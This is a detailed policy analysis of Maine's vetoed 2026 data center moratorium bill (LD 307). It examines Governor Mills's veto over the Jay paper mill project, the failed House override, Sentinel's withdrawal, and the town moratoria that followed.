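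Business groups said even a temporary halt would do lasting damage. Woodcock warned that it "would make Maine an outlier" and hurt the state's ability to compete. Diorio said it would signal that Maine was "closed for business," and Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Slams Maine Legislature for Job-Killing Data Center Moratorium* used almost the same words. On the House floor on April 14, Foster said, "This is all about jobs for me."

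The argument that a pause would make Maine an outlier was correct at the time, since no other state had passed such a law. But twelve others were considering similar measures, according to The Maine Wire, so investors could not assume they would avoid a pause by going elsewhere.

The evidence of harm to particular projects was better. The developers in Sanford and Jay both said that a temporary ban would effectively end their plans. Tony McDonald, the developer in Jay, already had his construction permits but worried about the approvals he would need after building. "I've got the permits to start, but I don't have the permits to end," he told the Sun Journal. A lender would have good reason to hesitate over such a project. At Loring, the 20-megawatt threshold had become an issue as LiquidCool tried to complete its financing, The County reported.

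These developers had an interest in saying the bill would kill their projects, and Loring's financing was already late. Still, their accounts make it plausible that a 15-month freeze could end a project that depended on borrowed money. They are much weaker evidence on whether new developers would avoid Maine after November 2027. A fixed end date should have reassured investors somewhat, though legislators could have extended the freeze, and the committee had considered one lasting until July 2028.

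Harrington also argued that a moratorium would harm the environment. He said that Maine could host data centers with clean energy, but that a moratorium would send them to states that rely on coal and make Maine "the tailpipe" for their pollution. A moratorium in one small state would do little to reduce the number of data centers nationwide. But his claim about clean energy did not fit the project in his own district, which was to run on natural gas for at least its first few years.

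## The veto and the failed override

Governor Mills agreed with much of LD 307. In the veto message that the Office of the Maine Governor released on April 24, 2026, she called a moratorium "appropriate," citing the effects of very large data centers on electricity rates and the environment elsewhere in the country. She supported the study council as well and promised to create one by executive order. Her objection was that the bill would also stop a $550 million data center planned at the closed Androscoggin Mill in Jay. In outline, she argued that:

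1. Maine should pause large data centers while it studies them, because of what they have done elsewhere.
2. The Jay project would avoid those harms by reusing the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment.
3. Jay needs the project, and local leaders want it.
4. Legislators should therefore have exempted it. They did not, so she would not sign.

Mills did not give the fourth step enough support. She had to accept or reject the pause as a whole, and rejecting it spared every other large project in Maine from the pause, including the 300-megawatt campus in Sanford, whose lead developer called the veto "courageous." Even if the Jay project deserved an exemption, the veto made sense only if losing it would have been worse than having no pause at all. Mills did not make that comparison in her message.

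Mills had a good case that Jay needed help. The mill made up about 22 percent of the town's tax base when it closed in 2023, according to the Office of the Maine Governor's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, and earlier plans to redevelop it had failed. Mills expected the data center to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. The estimate for permanent jobs may have been optimistic. Per megawatt, it was about the same as Lewiston's estimate for its own project but five times the estimate for Loring.

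### Whether Jay would have avoided the harms

The Jay data center was to draw 82 megawatts, four times the bill's threshold. At that rate around the clock, it would use about 718,000 megawatt-hours a year, equal to 6.3 percent of Maine's 2024 retail electricity sales.

Mills was probably right about the cost of power lines. The project would inherit the mill's 82-megawatt agreement with Central Maine Power, Maine Morning Star reported, and the agreement required the data center to pay for any upgrades. The project's developer, Tony McDonald, said the utility estimated that the grid could deliver up to 200 megawatts there without improvements. On those terms, other customers would not have paid for new equipment, and the data center's payments might have lowered their delivery rates.

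Her claim that the project would avoid "impacts to ratepayers" was too broad, though, because reusing a substation does not stop added demand from raising regional power prices. The mill had been closed for about three years, so the data center would have increased demand. The increase would have been about 0.3 percent of New England's summer peak, which would barely affect prices in an ordinary hour but could affect them more during a cold spell.

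The bill's sponsor, Representative Melanie Sachs, disputed that anyone had shown these benefits. She told the House that her committee had asked for proof that the data center would use little water and energy but had received no details (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*). Mills had also written that the project had "received several permits." Sachs said some of these were for an earlier project and that agencies had not yet issued others. McDonald's own account partly supports her, since he said the state's land-development permit would need updating.

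Mills and Sachs also disagreed about the project's history. Mills wrote that Jay had worked on it for two years, while Sachs said town officials learned of a data center only after she introduced her bill. Both may be partly right if the town spent two years trying to redevelop the mill and the data center came up late in that effort.

### The letters of support

Jay's select board and three Franklin County commissioners asked Mills to veto the bill. One selectman, Gary McGrane, abstained because he wanted more information, according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed after clearing legislative hurdle*. He was pleased with the veto, saying, "It buys us time."

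In July, the Bangor Daily News reported on emails it had obtained from the town, which show how some of this support reached the governor. In March, McDonald told Jay's town manager, Shiloh LaFreniere, that he had drafted an exemption "at the Governor's request" and that Mills wanted a letter from the town backing it. On April 15, the day after the bill passed, he sent LaFreniere a draft letter supporting a veto. He said someone had asked him for letters that would help give Mills "cover" against the many emails urging her to let the bill pass. LaFreniere quickly returned a letter signed by the selectmen.

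Ben Goodman, a spokesperson for Mills, disputed McDonald's description and said that asking for local views on a bill is standard practice. He added that the letters were useful because legislators never held a public hearing on the moratorium. His point about the legislature's process was fair, but letters arranged by a developer are a poor substitute for a hearing. They are good evidence of what Jay's officials wanted but much weaker evidence of what its residents thought, and the town could not speak for customers elsewhere who might share the project's costs.

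### Exempting one project or setting a general test

Mills's reasons for exempting the Jay project also applied to the Loring project, which would have reused an existing building at a former major employer and, at 26 megawatts, was a third the size of Jay. An exemption that named only Jay would have frozen Loring while letting the larger project go ahead. A fairer exemption would have listed the features that made Jay acceptable and applied to any project that met them.

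In the override debate, Representative Ambureen Rana, a Bangor Democrat, objected to any exemption, saying that exceptions for certain places would not work because a data center's effects could reach beyond town lines (Kail, *Maine Legislature fails to reverse Janet Mills' veto of data center ban*). Her objection is a good reason not to exempt a project solely because its town supports it. It is a weaker argument against a test that requires the developer to show that other people would not have to pay.

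Committee Amendment B, the version of LD 307 that legislators passed over, had such a test. Jay appeared to meet most of it:

| What Amendment B required | Jay's position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Control of the site | McDonald's company owned the mill |
| A grid agreement, or spare capacity without upgrades billed to others | The mill's 82-megawatt agreement |
| Ability to sign a construction contract and commit money promptly | Under contract with Sentinel Data Centers, which planned to open in early 2028 |
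| Payment for any grid upgrades | Promised in the utility agreement |
| No material rise in delivery costs, harm to local water or higher gas costs | Developer's assurances, with few details made public |

The PUC would have examined the assurances in the last row in a formal case, with evidence. That would have served Mills's purpose and answered much of Sachs's complaint about missing proof. McDonald would still have faced some risk, because the PUC could refuse a project that met every test. He also could not have applied until the law took effect on July 29. Sentinel withdrew in June, so unless an exemption process had persuaded it to stay, the PUC might have found nobody ready to build. The pause would then have remained in force for the rest of Maine.

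Mills could fairly say that legislators had turned down a compromise, because the House had rejected Sachs's exemption amendment on April 6. Representative Tracy Quint, a Republican from Hodgdon who had voted for the amendment, said in the override debate that both parties had failed the state by not making an exception for Jay.

Sachs said Mills could also protect Jay, without leaving the rest of the state open to data centers, by ordering her own temporary halt to permits from state and "quasi-state" agencies. An order that exempted Jay would have matched the position in the veto message almost exactly. But it is unclear whether a governor can stop agencies from processing applications that state law requires them to review, and the halt would not have covered town permits. Mills instead signed an executive order on April 29 that created an advisory council.

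### Existing rules as a safeguard

Mills wrote that the Jay project, like "any other proposed data center in Maine," would have to meet requirements for grid connections, environmental permits, traffic and noise. McDonald agreed, telling Connecticut Public in *'Incredibly disappointed'* (2026) that Maine regulates development so heavily that inappropriate projects like those in other states could not be built there.

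This argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of the message. If existing rules were enough for any data center, Maine had little need for the moratorium that Mills called appropriate. Otherwise, those rules could not settle doubts about the Jay project.

The main gap in those rules was electricity, since no state permit depends on how much electricity a data center uses. Jay's inherited grid connection made the project inexpensive to supply with power, but it also meant the PUC might have had little occasion to examine the effect on electricity costs. Jay officials said the town's land-use rules did not require local approval for the project either.

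### How others responded

In the Maine House Democrats' *Sachs issues statement on governor's decision to veto bill*, Sachs called the veto "simply wrong" and accused Mills of rejecting the advice of her own Artificial Intelligence Task Force. The task force had recommended a playbook for data center proposals, which a council could write without a moratorium, so Mills had not rejected its advice outright. Sachs also said Mills was resisting "the will of a majority of Maine people," but the University of New Hampshire's June poll found only a plurality in favor of a statewide halt.

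Her point about timing was more persuasive. Sachs told Connecticut Public that a non-emergency law introduced the following year would not take effect until November 2027. If legislators adjourned on their statutory date in June, the law could take effect in mid-September. Either way, developers would have well over a year to seek permits under the old rules.

On the day of the veto, Maureen Drouin, who directs Maine Conservation Voters, said Mills was "passing the buck to the next Governor," who would have to rein in data centers after they arrived. By July, all three candidates to succeed Mills, including the Republican, Bobby Charles, had said they would have signed the bill.

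Seth Berry of Our Power called the concern about Jay "a pretext and a poor excuse." After the emails came out, he repeated the charge and said the developer had offered only promises. The emails support his complaint about promises better than his charge of pretext. They show that Mills's office had worried about Jay since at least late March, which suggests that her stated reason was real. But they also show how closely her office worked with the developer who stood to benefit.

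The Maine State Chamber of Commerce praised the veto. In a statement to Mainebiz, it said that projects like Jay's could be a "meaningful opportunity" for towns that needed jobs and tax revenue. It also offered to work with the state on managing peak demand, generating power on site and ensuring that all electric customers benefited. Americans for Prosperity said Mills had shown that Maine was "open for business."

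The New England district of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers also praised Mills, saying projects like those in Jay and Sanford should be "judged on the facts." McDonald had asked the union to speak up for her after the veto, according to the Bangor Daily News. The union's leaders already favored his project, and the union had opposed moratoria elsewhere, so its support was unlikely to be just a favor to him.

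### The override vote

To override a veto in Maine, two-thirds of the members present in each chamber must vote for the bill again. The chamber of the bill's sponsor votes first, as Preti Flaherty's *Legislature Finally Adjourns Sine Die* (2026) explains. For LD 307 that was the House. In practice the House counted two-thirds of the members who voted, so the number needed changed with attendance:

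| Vote | Members voting | Two-thirds | Votes for the bill | Short by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House enactment, April 14 | 141 | 94 | 79 | 15 |
| Senate enactment, April 14 | 34 | 23 | 21 | 2 |
| House override, April 29 | 137 | 92 | 72 | 20 |

The House was therefore the main obstacle from the start. Sachs herself predicted that the override would fail.

The House debated for more than an hour on April 29, and a motion to cut the debate short lost 65–70, according to LegiScan. Sachs said Mills had given up protection for 1.4 million people in exchange for one project that promised 100 jobs "without proof." Representative Daniel Ankeles, a Brunswick Democrat, thought the Jay project might have survived the pause in some form, although McDonald had told Jay's select board in March that the moratorium would kill it. Representative Steven Foster, the Dexter Republican who had opposed the bill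 throughout, called it an issue of local control. House Republican Billy Bob Faulkingham of Winter Harbor said data centers mattered for national security and the country's enemies would keep building them.

The override failed, 72–65. Even if all 13 members who did not vote had voted yes, the bill would have had 85 votes out of 150, and it needed 100.

*Maine Lawmakers Uphold Mills' Surprise Veto of AI Datacenter Moratorium* (Othot, 2026) reports that most members voted with their party, though a few on each side crossed over. Quint and fellow Republican John Eder voted to override the veto, and Tiffany Roberts, a Democrat, voted to sustain it.

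The bill had lost ten votes since the House approved its text on April 6, and much of the loss came from members who had wanted exemptions. Of the 29 members who had wanted them on April 6, 19 still voted for the bill that day after the exemptions failed. The Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026) shows that all 29 voted again on April 29, but only 13 supported the override. At least six of them, including Representatives Rollins and Woodsome, had therefore voted for the bill without exemptions and later sided with Mills. Representative Flynn moved the other way, from opposing the bill to supporting the override. Absences probably explain much of the remaining loss, since 13 members missed the override vote and six had missed the April 6 vote.

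The switches suggest that Mills's argument about Jay changed the votes of some members who already agreed with it, though reluctance to overrule a governor could also explain them.

The Senate never voted on the LD 307 veto because the House had already failed to override it. Kail reported that senators sustained the veto 20–11, but that was the vote on LD 1911, a bill to seal some criminal records that Mills had vetoed the same day. Othot and Preti Flaherty both give 20–11 as the LD 1911 vote, and LegiScan lists no Senate override vote on LD 307.

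### The Senate primary

Mills was running for the U.S. Senate when she vetoed the bill. Her main opponent in the June 9 Democratic primary was Graham Platner, an oyster farmer and military veteran, and the winner would face the Republican incumbent, Susan Collins. Platner led by more than 25 percentage points in polls at the time, Energy Connects reported, although Mills had the support of the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer.

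Before the veto, Platner told NBC News that Mills should sign the bill. He called the bill a "Band-Aid" and said the federal government should set AI standards that protected workers. When reporters asked for his response to the veto, his campaign referred them to that interview. Mills repeated the explanation from her veto message to the Bangor Daily News, saying that a pause made sense but the Jay project could revive a town that had lost its mill.

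There is little evidence that the race influenced her decision. Nearly every Democratic legislator had backed the bill, so a veto was unlikely to win her votes in a Democratic primary. Her office had also spent weeks trying to protect Jay while an exemption was still possible. McDonald's email about "cover" suggests that people around Mills knew the veto would be unpopular, but it is his account of what they wanted. In another email, he wrote that she was getting "an enormous amount of pushback" from her own party. Neither email suggests that she expected to gain politically from the veto.

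Mills suspended her campaign on the morning of April 30, the day after the override failed. In her statement, which Preti Flaherty published in full, she said she did not have the money to continue, and she did not mention data centers. Her withdrawal made Platner the likely nominee (Maine County Commissioners Association, 2026). The veto may have lost her some support, but she was already far behind when she issued it.

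## The Jay mill project that the veto was meant to protect

International Paper opened the Androscoggin Mill in 1965 in Jay, a town of 4,674 people, according to New England Business Media. The mill once employed more than a thousand workers. In 2020 its digester, the pressure vessel that cooks wood chips into pulp, exploded. Mainebiz's *Planning advances for redevelopment of former paper mill in Jay* reports that the mill's last owner, Pixelle Specialty Solutions, kept it running for a while on pulp from elsewhere but stopped making paper in March 2023.

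JGT2 Redevelopment bought the site for cash that December. JGT2 is a joint venture of two industrial equipment resellers and a company that Tony McDonald, a Portland commercial real estate broker, founded to invest in the mill. The 1,000-acre site had rail lines, a dedicated gas line, 1.4 million square feet of buildings and three gas turbines that could send 150 megawatts to the grid.

Their first plan was for Godfrey Forest Products to build a plant on 84 acres of the site to make oriented strand board, a wood construction panel. Governor Mills announced the plan at the mill. In *Governor Mills Announces Plans for Construction of Manufacturing Facility*, her office promised about 125 jobs. McDonald later said that federal tariffs had undermined Godfrey's financing and that the company had withdrawn.

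### The plan with Sentinel

The data center plan became public in March 2026, when The Maine Monitor's *Proposed Maine data center ban would kill plans* reported that Sentinel Data Centers, a New York company, had agreed to occupy 1 million square feet on two floors of the mill. McDonald told the Sun Journal that he had not tried to keep the project secret. He thought it had attracted little notice because it needed no zoning change or planning board approval and he was not seeking tax breaks.

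JGT2's contract required it to strip the buildings and hand them over by January 1, 2027. McDonald said in The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center plan faces final test on ‘Veto Day’* that Sentinel would spend 2027 developing the site and open in early 2028. The $550 million price covered the real estate, and the computers might cost at least another $550 million.

Sentinel planned a co-location data center, which rents space to several customers who install their own computers, so its business depended on finding tenants. McDonald contrasted this arrangement with the huge AI campuses that worried legislators, saying that "instead of one big brain," Jay would have many little ones. But he also told the town's select board that the center would be built as a "small language model," which is a kind of AI system. Having several customers also doesn't make a data center small, and JGT2 hoped to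 expand well beyond the original 82 megawatts.

### Where the power would come from

McDonald's main assurance about electric bills was that the mill already had the power supply and grid connection it needed, but his descriptions of that supply varied. The Maine Monitor's *Jay Select Board approves town meeting warrant, backs data center plan* and the Sun Journal reported different figures from the same select board meeting on March 23. After Sentinel left, McDonald gave another version in Bruns's *SHUTDOWN 2.0*, an article for a corporate real estate magazine.

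| When | Power supply described | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, before the data center plan | 75 MW of solar, with the gas turbines running only at times of peak demand | Mainebiz |
| Early March 2026 | 150 MW of solar in place of the gas turbine | The Maine Monitor |
| March 23, 2026 | Up to 150 MW of solar, with no more than 25 MW from Central Maine Power on cloudy days | The Maine Monitor |
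| March 23, 2026 | Initial demand of about 82 MW, possibly more later | Sun Journal |
| After Sentinel left | 82 MW from Central Maine Power, expandable to 200 or 220 MW | Bruns |

The two accounts of March 23 are hard to reconcile. If the data center needed 82 megawatts and took only 25 from Central Maine Power (CMP), it would need another 57 from on-site sources at night, when solar panels produce nothing. McDonald said the Maine Public Utilities Commission had approved the use of hydroelectric power at the site, but the plant next to the mill can produce only 25 megawatts. The remaining 32 megawatts would require gas turbines or very large batteries. Perhaps 82 megawatts was the size of the utility connection and the data center would at first have used much less. At 25 megawatts around the clock, it would use electricity equal to 1.9 percent of what Maine bought in 2024, compared with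 6.3 percent at 82 megawatts.

The solar figure was also doubtful. JGT2's engineering consultant had found in 2024 that the site could support 75 megawatts of panels, half of what McDonald later described. Mainebiz reported that 75 megawatts could power 25,000 homes, which at Maine's average use is about 165,000 megawatt-hours a year. Twice as many panels would produce about 330,000 megawatt-hours, less than half of the 718,000 that a constant 82-megawatt load would use in a year.

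### Whether ratepayers would have been spared

In discussing ratepayers, McDonald argued that a data center at the mill would not affect the grid because the mill had long generated its own power. McDonald also argued that the data center could slightly lower rates by sharing the grid's fixed costs. But the more of its own power the data center generated, the less it would buy through the utility's lines, and the smaller those savings would be.

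A new customer that bought 82 megawatts around the clock would save a typical home about $1.55 a month on a grid with $600 million a year in fixed costs and sales close to Maine's. A customer that bought 25 megawatts would save it about 50 cents. Both estimates assume that the customer pays the average rate and needs no new equipment. They are upper limits, since a large industrial customer would probably pay less than the average rate.

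The mill's 82-megawatt agreement with CMP was the best evidence that other customers would not have to pay for new lines. For an expansion to 200 megawatts, the public had only McDonald's assurance, and he acknowledged that exceeding 82 megawatts would require a regional grid review.

The agreement did not address supply prices. Replacing the gas turbines with solar panels could have made a winter shortage worse. New England's supply can be tightest on a January evening, when solar panels produce nothing but the turbines could run if they had fuel. If all 150 megawatts of turbines would otherwise have been available, retiring them and adding a data center that drew 82 megawatts from the grid would have left the region 232 megawatts worse off at that hour. The loss would have been smaller if the turbines could not get gas, or if JGT2 had kept some of them.

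### Water

The data center would have drawn about 300,000 gallons a day from the Androscoggin River. The mill had used at least 35 million gallons a day, so McDonald was right that the data center would use less than 1 percent as much. He called the cooling system closed-loop, but it would still have lost water to evaporation, and the 300,000 gallons would have replaced that water.

At 82 megawatts, that comes to about 1.3 million gallons a year per megawatt, toward the low end of the range a federal engineer later gave the state's advisory council. At 25 megawatts, it would be 4.4 million, toward the high end. The comparison with the mill is still fair, and water was probably one of the weaker reasons to oppose a data center at this site.

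### Jobs and taxes

McDonald predicted 800 to 1,000 construction jobs and 125 to 150 permanent ones. In her veto message, Mills used the more cautious figures of more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. She gave no source for them, and they may be the developer's figures rounded down, so they don't independently support his prediction.

McDonald's upper estimate works out to 1.8 permanent jobs per megawatt, about one and a half times the ratio Lewiston expected from its smaller project. A co-location center might need more staff than a single-user center because its customers have their own equipment to look after. McDonald said more than 80 percent of the permanent workers would come from western Maine. Even 150 jobs would have replaced only a small part of the mill's former workforce, and nearly 150 had been promised at the strand board plant.

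The tax benefit was potentially much larger. Jay's town manager, Shiloh LaFreniere, estimated that a $550 million property would bring in more than $6 million a year in taxes at the current rate. That is three times the town's largest spending item for 2026, the $2 million public works budget. Unlike Lewiston, Jay had not offered to return any of the money to the developer.

Taxes on the computers could have brought in even more. McDonald said that a data center's taxable equipment is typically worth 1.5 to 2 times what the center costs to build, which would put the equipment at Jay at $825 million to $1.1 billion. At the rate implied by LaFreniere's estimate, the tax on it would be $9 million to $12 million in the first year and would fall as the equipment aged. A law that Mills signed in 2026 excluded new data centers from the state's business equipment tax exemption, which made the project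 more valuable to Jay and more expensive for Sentinel's tenants.

All of these estimates assumed that Sentinel would finish the building and fill it. Sachs told the Press Herald that legislators had asked the developers and the Mills administration for evidence for the claims about jobs and tax revenue and had received none. A staffing plan, payroll records from Sentinel's other data centers or an independent appraisal would have helped legislators assess those claims.

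### Sentinel's withdrawal

Sentinel withdrew in June 2026, less than two months after the veto. LaFreniere announced that the company had notified JGT2 "of their intent not to move forward at this point," according to NHPR's *Developer halts plans for data center at former Jay paper mill* (2026). She said the project was on hold while JGT2 talked with other interested parties. Mills's spokesperson said the governor was disappointed and would continue to help Jay redevelop the mill.

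Sachs said the benefits now seemed "overstated at best," according to Maine Morning Star's *Jay data center on hold indefinitely as company backs out* (2026). McDonald blamed the project's opponents. Days after the withdrawal, he told Bruns that Sentinel had been seeking commitments for 2028 from customers, who worried that someone might delay or stop the project. He thought they had overreacted but said he understood their concern.

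### Did the moratorium fight drive Sentinel away?

McDonald's explanation is plausible even though the bill was dead by the time Sentinel left. The next legislature could have passed another moratorium in 2027, and an ordinary law could have taken effect that fall, a few months before the data center was due to open. A tenant that needed working computers in early 2028 had good reason to prefer a site without that risk. McDonald had also said in March, well before he needed to explain a failed deal, that Sentinel was "very concerned" about the bill.

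But McDonald was still trying to sell or lease the site, so he had a reason to blame politics instead of the site's shortcomings. His account of Sentinel's reasons is also secondhand, and Sentinel had declined an interview in March. By his account, Sentinel had not yet secured the tenants it wanted. Tenants might have been reluctant to come to Maine anyway because of its expensive power and distance from large cities. Nautilus had already given up on another mill data center, in Millinocket, after failing to get the AI customer it wanted. The Bangor Daily News reported that cancellation in April 2025, ten months before Sachs proposed the moratorium. The new tax on equipment may also have mattered in Jay.

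Tony Buxton, an energy lobbyist working with McDonald, predicted in March that no company would propose a new project until legislators settled LD 307. Developers kept looking at Maine after the bill's defeat. *A data center developer has quietly eyed Bucksport's former mill site* (Walztoni, 2026) reported that data center representatives had visited a closed paper mill in Bucksport by late September. A visit is a much smaller step than a commitment to build, so this is only weak evidence that the dispute had done little damage.

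Sachs's criticism is a separate question. Sentinel's departure shows that the jobs and revenue were less certain than they sounded when Mills described the project as "under contract," but not that a completed data center would have employed fewer than 100 people or paid less tax than expected. A contract gives a town little security if the operator can leave before taking possession of the building.

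Sentinel's correspondence with prospective tenants would be the best evidence of why it left. McDonald's explanation would be much stronger if tenants were ready to sign before Sachs proposed the moratorium on February 12 and then pulled back. If they had shown little interest before February, the fight over the bill was probably not the main cause. It would also help to know where the tenants went, since any who chose another state with a pending moratorium bill were probably not leaving to avoid political risk.

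The contract between JGT2 and Sentinel might also show whether Sentinel's right to leave was unconditional or depended on new legislation or on signing tenants. Judging whether the job estimates were sound would still require the staffing and tax records that legislators had asked for.

For now, the most likely explanation is that the moratorium fight made it harder for Sentinel to sign the tenants it still needed, though how much harder is unknown.

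### The new applications

McDonald said in June that the project was "not dead" and that he had two other offers for a data center and interest from manufacturers. On November 9, JGT2 revived the plan. *Former Jay paper mill again eyed for data center* (McGuire, 2026) described permits that would let the company install computing equipment, a new sewer and backup power. *Developer revives data center plan for old Maine paper mill* (Valigra, 2026) called the project an AI data center, a label McDonald had resisted in the spring. Published summaries of both reports identify JGT2 as the owner but do not name an operator to replace Sentinel.

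The applications also help clarify what Mills meant in April when she wrote that the project had "received several permits." JGT2 had earlier applied to take over the paper mill's licenses for site development, wastewater, air emissions and solid waste, according to an order from the Maine Department of Environmental Protection. Those licenses were useful for clearing and reusing the property, but Pixelle had held them to run a paper mill. Unless the design changed substantially after Sentinel left, the project Mills defended still needed significant state approvals. The new sewer may be needed because another company, JayCo, has since bought the mill's wastewater treatment area.

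The day after JGT2 filed, Governor-elect Hannah Pingree, who will succeed Mills in January 2027, said that Jay should not be a data center "testing ground" (Valigra 2026, *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*). Her objection does not by itself block the permits, because the department has to judge applications against environmental standards in state law. But prospective tenants can infer from it that the next governor is much less enthusiastic about the project than Mills was.

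The department could still be reviewing the applications when Pingree takes office. If the review takes as long as it usually does for a wastewater license, the department would decide between early June and early August 2027. By then, legislators might have passed a new moratorium.

As of early December 2026, the data center was still a proposal. JGT2 planned an open house on December 10 to answer questions about putting it in part of the mill, according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay Select Board updated on plans for three large-scale projects*. If JGT2 signs an operator and tenants while the threat of another moratorium remains, that would weaken McDonald's claim that political risk drove Sentinel away. If the project fails again, the reason would be less clear, because tenants could again be worried about either the politics or the site.

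## Town and city moratoria after the veto

Because Maine had no statewide pause, its towns and cities began adopting their own. House Speaker Ryan Fecteau, a Biddeford Democrat who called the veto a "disastrous decision," used a social media post to urge local leaders to adopt pauses, Central Maine reported. Representative Melanie Sachs, LD 307's sponsor, also told towns to consider it. By early November 2026, at least 29 municipalities had acted, most by choosing a temporary pause, which state law allows under certain conditions.

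### What state law requires

Section 4356 of Title 30-A, the part of Maine law on municipalities and counties, applies to any local moratorium on processing or issuing development permits. Under the text in the Maine Legislature's *§4356. Moratoria*, a town must need the pause for at least one of these reasons:

- Without it, public facilities would run short or become overburdened, either during the pause or because of a development that someone has proposed or that the town expects.
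- Existing plans, ordinances and other laws are inadequate to prevent "serious public harm" from development in the area.

The second reason is easier to use against data centers because many local codes have no standards for them, while a town needs some idea of a data center's size to show that it would overload the water or sewer system. The second reason still requires the town to find a risk of serious harm, and Maine had no large data centers to provide local evidence. *Understanding Moratoriums* (2023), a guide for towns by the Maine law firm Rudman Winchell, stresses that facts should support these findings. A town with no proposal in front of it has to rely mostly on what happened in other states, and a developer could challenge that in court.

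A moratorium can initially last up to 180 days. The town can extend it by up to 180 days at a time if it finds that the problem still exists and that the town is making reasonable progress toward solving it. The law does not limit the number of extensions, but a town that had done no work on new rules would struggle to justify even one. A town would have to extend its moratorium twice to match the 15-month freeze that LD 307 would have imposed.

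Who votes on a moratorium depends on the form of local government. Where a council is the legislative body, it votes and can often adopt a moratorium within weeks. In many smaller towns, residents vote at a town meeting. Unless a charter or another law provides otherwise, the town must first post the proposed ordinance, according to the Maine Legislature. The process can take months. Wiscasset's select board discussed a draft on August 18 and had to approve it by about September 1 to get it on the November ballot, according to Wiscasset Newspaper's *Board gets thanks for eying data center temp ban*. After voters adopt a moratorium, the select board can extend it without another town vote if it gives notice and holds a hearing.

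A moratorium can also apply to an application that a developer has already filed. Maine's general rule protecting pending applications (Title 1, section 302) does not cover those that officials have yet to review. Towns can go further by stating that the moratorium applies despite this rule. The Town of Durham (2024) did so in a moratorium on battery storage that covered applications filed up to several days before the ordinance was final. The City of Brewer (2025) used similar wording in its pause on large solar projects. However, section 4356 covers only the processing and issuing of permits, so it does not authorize a town to cancel a permit it has already granted.

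### Sanford, Scarborough and other early pauses

Sanford's city council adopted its 91-day pause in May, set to end on August 21. The pause stalled the Sanford Woods campus, which by then was expected to need between 100 and 300 megawatts. Mayor Becky Brink said the city had been counting on a statewide moratorium and that "the state let us down."

Sanford chose a pause of about half the 180 days the law allowed. City Manager Steven Buck said the city already had regulations but needed to work out how they applied to a new kind of development. Unlike the drafts in Scarborough, Westbrook and Brunswick, Sanford's proposed ordinance included a statement of the council's support for economic development, which may explain the shorter pause. In June, Sanford used the full 180 days to halt a $65 million sludge treatment plant (Driscoll 2026, *Sanford City Council approves moratorium that pauses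 sludge treatment plant*).

In Scarborough, a plan for a data center on a 52-acre lot west of the Maine Turnpike became public a few days after the veto. The town council halted the plan on June 3 by approving a 180-day pause, according to *Scarborough Town Council imposes data center moratorium* (Cloteaux, 2026). The developer had filed in April, but officials had rejected the application as incomplete, so it probably did not count as pending. The draft ordinance was also retroactive to April 1, early enough to cover the project. Council chair Cory Fellows said the pause was not aimed at any specific project.

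Other councils acted before anyone had proposed a data center. Brunswick approved its moratorium on June 1, and Gorham's council voted 7–0 for one it could extend, the Press Herald reported. South Portland had not adopted a moratorium by June 29, though many of its neighbors had (Richie, 2026, *Maine towns are passing moratoriums on data centers. Why hasn’t South Portland?*). Hampden's council decided against one in July after discussing how the town would approve or deny a data center without one (Turman, 2026, *Hampden councilors decide against data center ban*).

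### Small towns and the November votes

By late summer, the idea of a moratorium had spread to towns unlikely to attract a developer. Dixfield, a town of fewer than 2,300 people near Jay, scheduled a vote after rumors of a data center, the Bangor Daily News reported. In September, Dover-Foxcroft was considering a six-month pause, although a project there was unlikely (O'Connor, 2026, *Why this conservative Maine town is trying to ban data centers*).

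A pause in such a town has little downside and protects against learning of a project too late. Tanya Emery of the Maine Municipal Association said most local discussions were speculative, but that it was better to have them "before you get a knock on the door." Residents of Wiscasset and Lewiston had learned of projects late, and Jay officials found out about their town's project only after the Bangor Daily News reported it.

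Developers had shown interest in some of the smaller places. Eastport's moratorium paused a proposed underwater data center that residents, legislators and the Passamaquoddy tribe had opposed. Bucksport approved a moratorium in October, after data center representatives had visited a closed mill there. It could end in less than six months if the town updates its rules sooner (Walztoni, 2026, *Bucksport approves temporary data center ban*).

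On November 3, 2026, voters in at least eight towns approved restrictions, The Maine Monitor reported. Seven towns adopted 180-day pauses, and North Berwick adopted a permanent ban with 78 percent of the vote. North Berwick officials had skipped a moratorium because they thought going straight to the ballot could produce a ban sooner (Oss, 2026, *Why North Berwick plans to skip a data center moratorium*). A permanent ban also avoids the 180-day limit on moratoria, because it changes what the town allows instead of suspending its permit process, and it stays in force until the town repeals it.

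North Berwick's margin was larger than the roughly two-thirds share of Mainers who told the University of New Hampshire in June that they opposed a data center in their own town. But towns that put the question on the ballot probably had more opponents than average, so their results don't measure statewide opinion.

| Place | Date in 2026 | Length | Vote | Known project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangor | April 13 | 180 days | Council, 9–0 | None |
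| Sanford | May | 91 days | Council approved | Sanford Woods, 100 to 300 MW |
| Brunswick | June 1 | 180 days | Council approved | None |
| Scarborough | June 3 | 180 days | Council approved | Data center on a 52-acre lot |
| Bucksport | October | Up to six months | Town approved | Developer visits to the old mill |
| North Berwick | November 3 | Permanent | 78% of voters | None |
| Seven other towns | November 3 | 180 days | Voters approved | |

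The Maine Monitor had counted at least 21 municipalities with similar ordinances on October 28. Adding the eight from November gives at least 29, or about 6 percent of Maine's nearly 500 municipalities. This total includes any municipality known to have adopted a restriction, so fewer may have one in force now. Sanford's pause was due to end in August. If Brunswick's and Scarborough's pauses ran from the day of the vote, they ended in the last days of November unless the councils extended them.

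### Which data centers the pauses cover

Several towns set much lower thresholds than the 20 megawatts in LD 307. Sanford's proposed ordinance covered data centers with at least 10,000 square feet of floor space or 1 megawatt of electrical demand. Brunswick's first draft used 10,000 square feet or 20 megawatts, and councilors then lowered the electrical threshold to 1 megawatt. Westbrook's proposal had no minimum size.

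A data center that draws 1 megawatt around the clock uses as much electricity as about 1,300 Maine homes. LD 307 would have allowed the 2-megawatt first phase planned at Loring, but the Sanford and Brunswick moratoria would have barred a project that large. Floor space is a useful second test because it appears on a building plan, so a town can apply it even if the developer won't disclose how much power the project needs.

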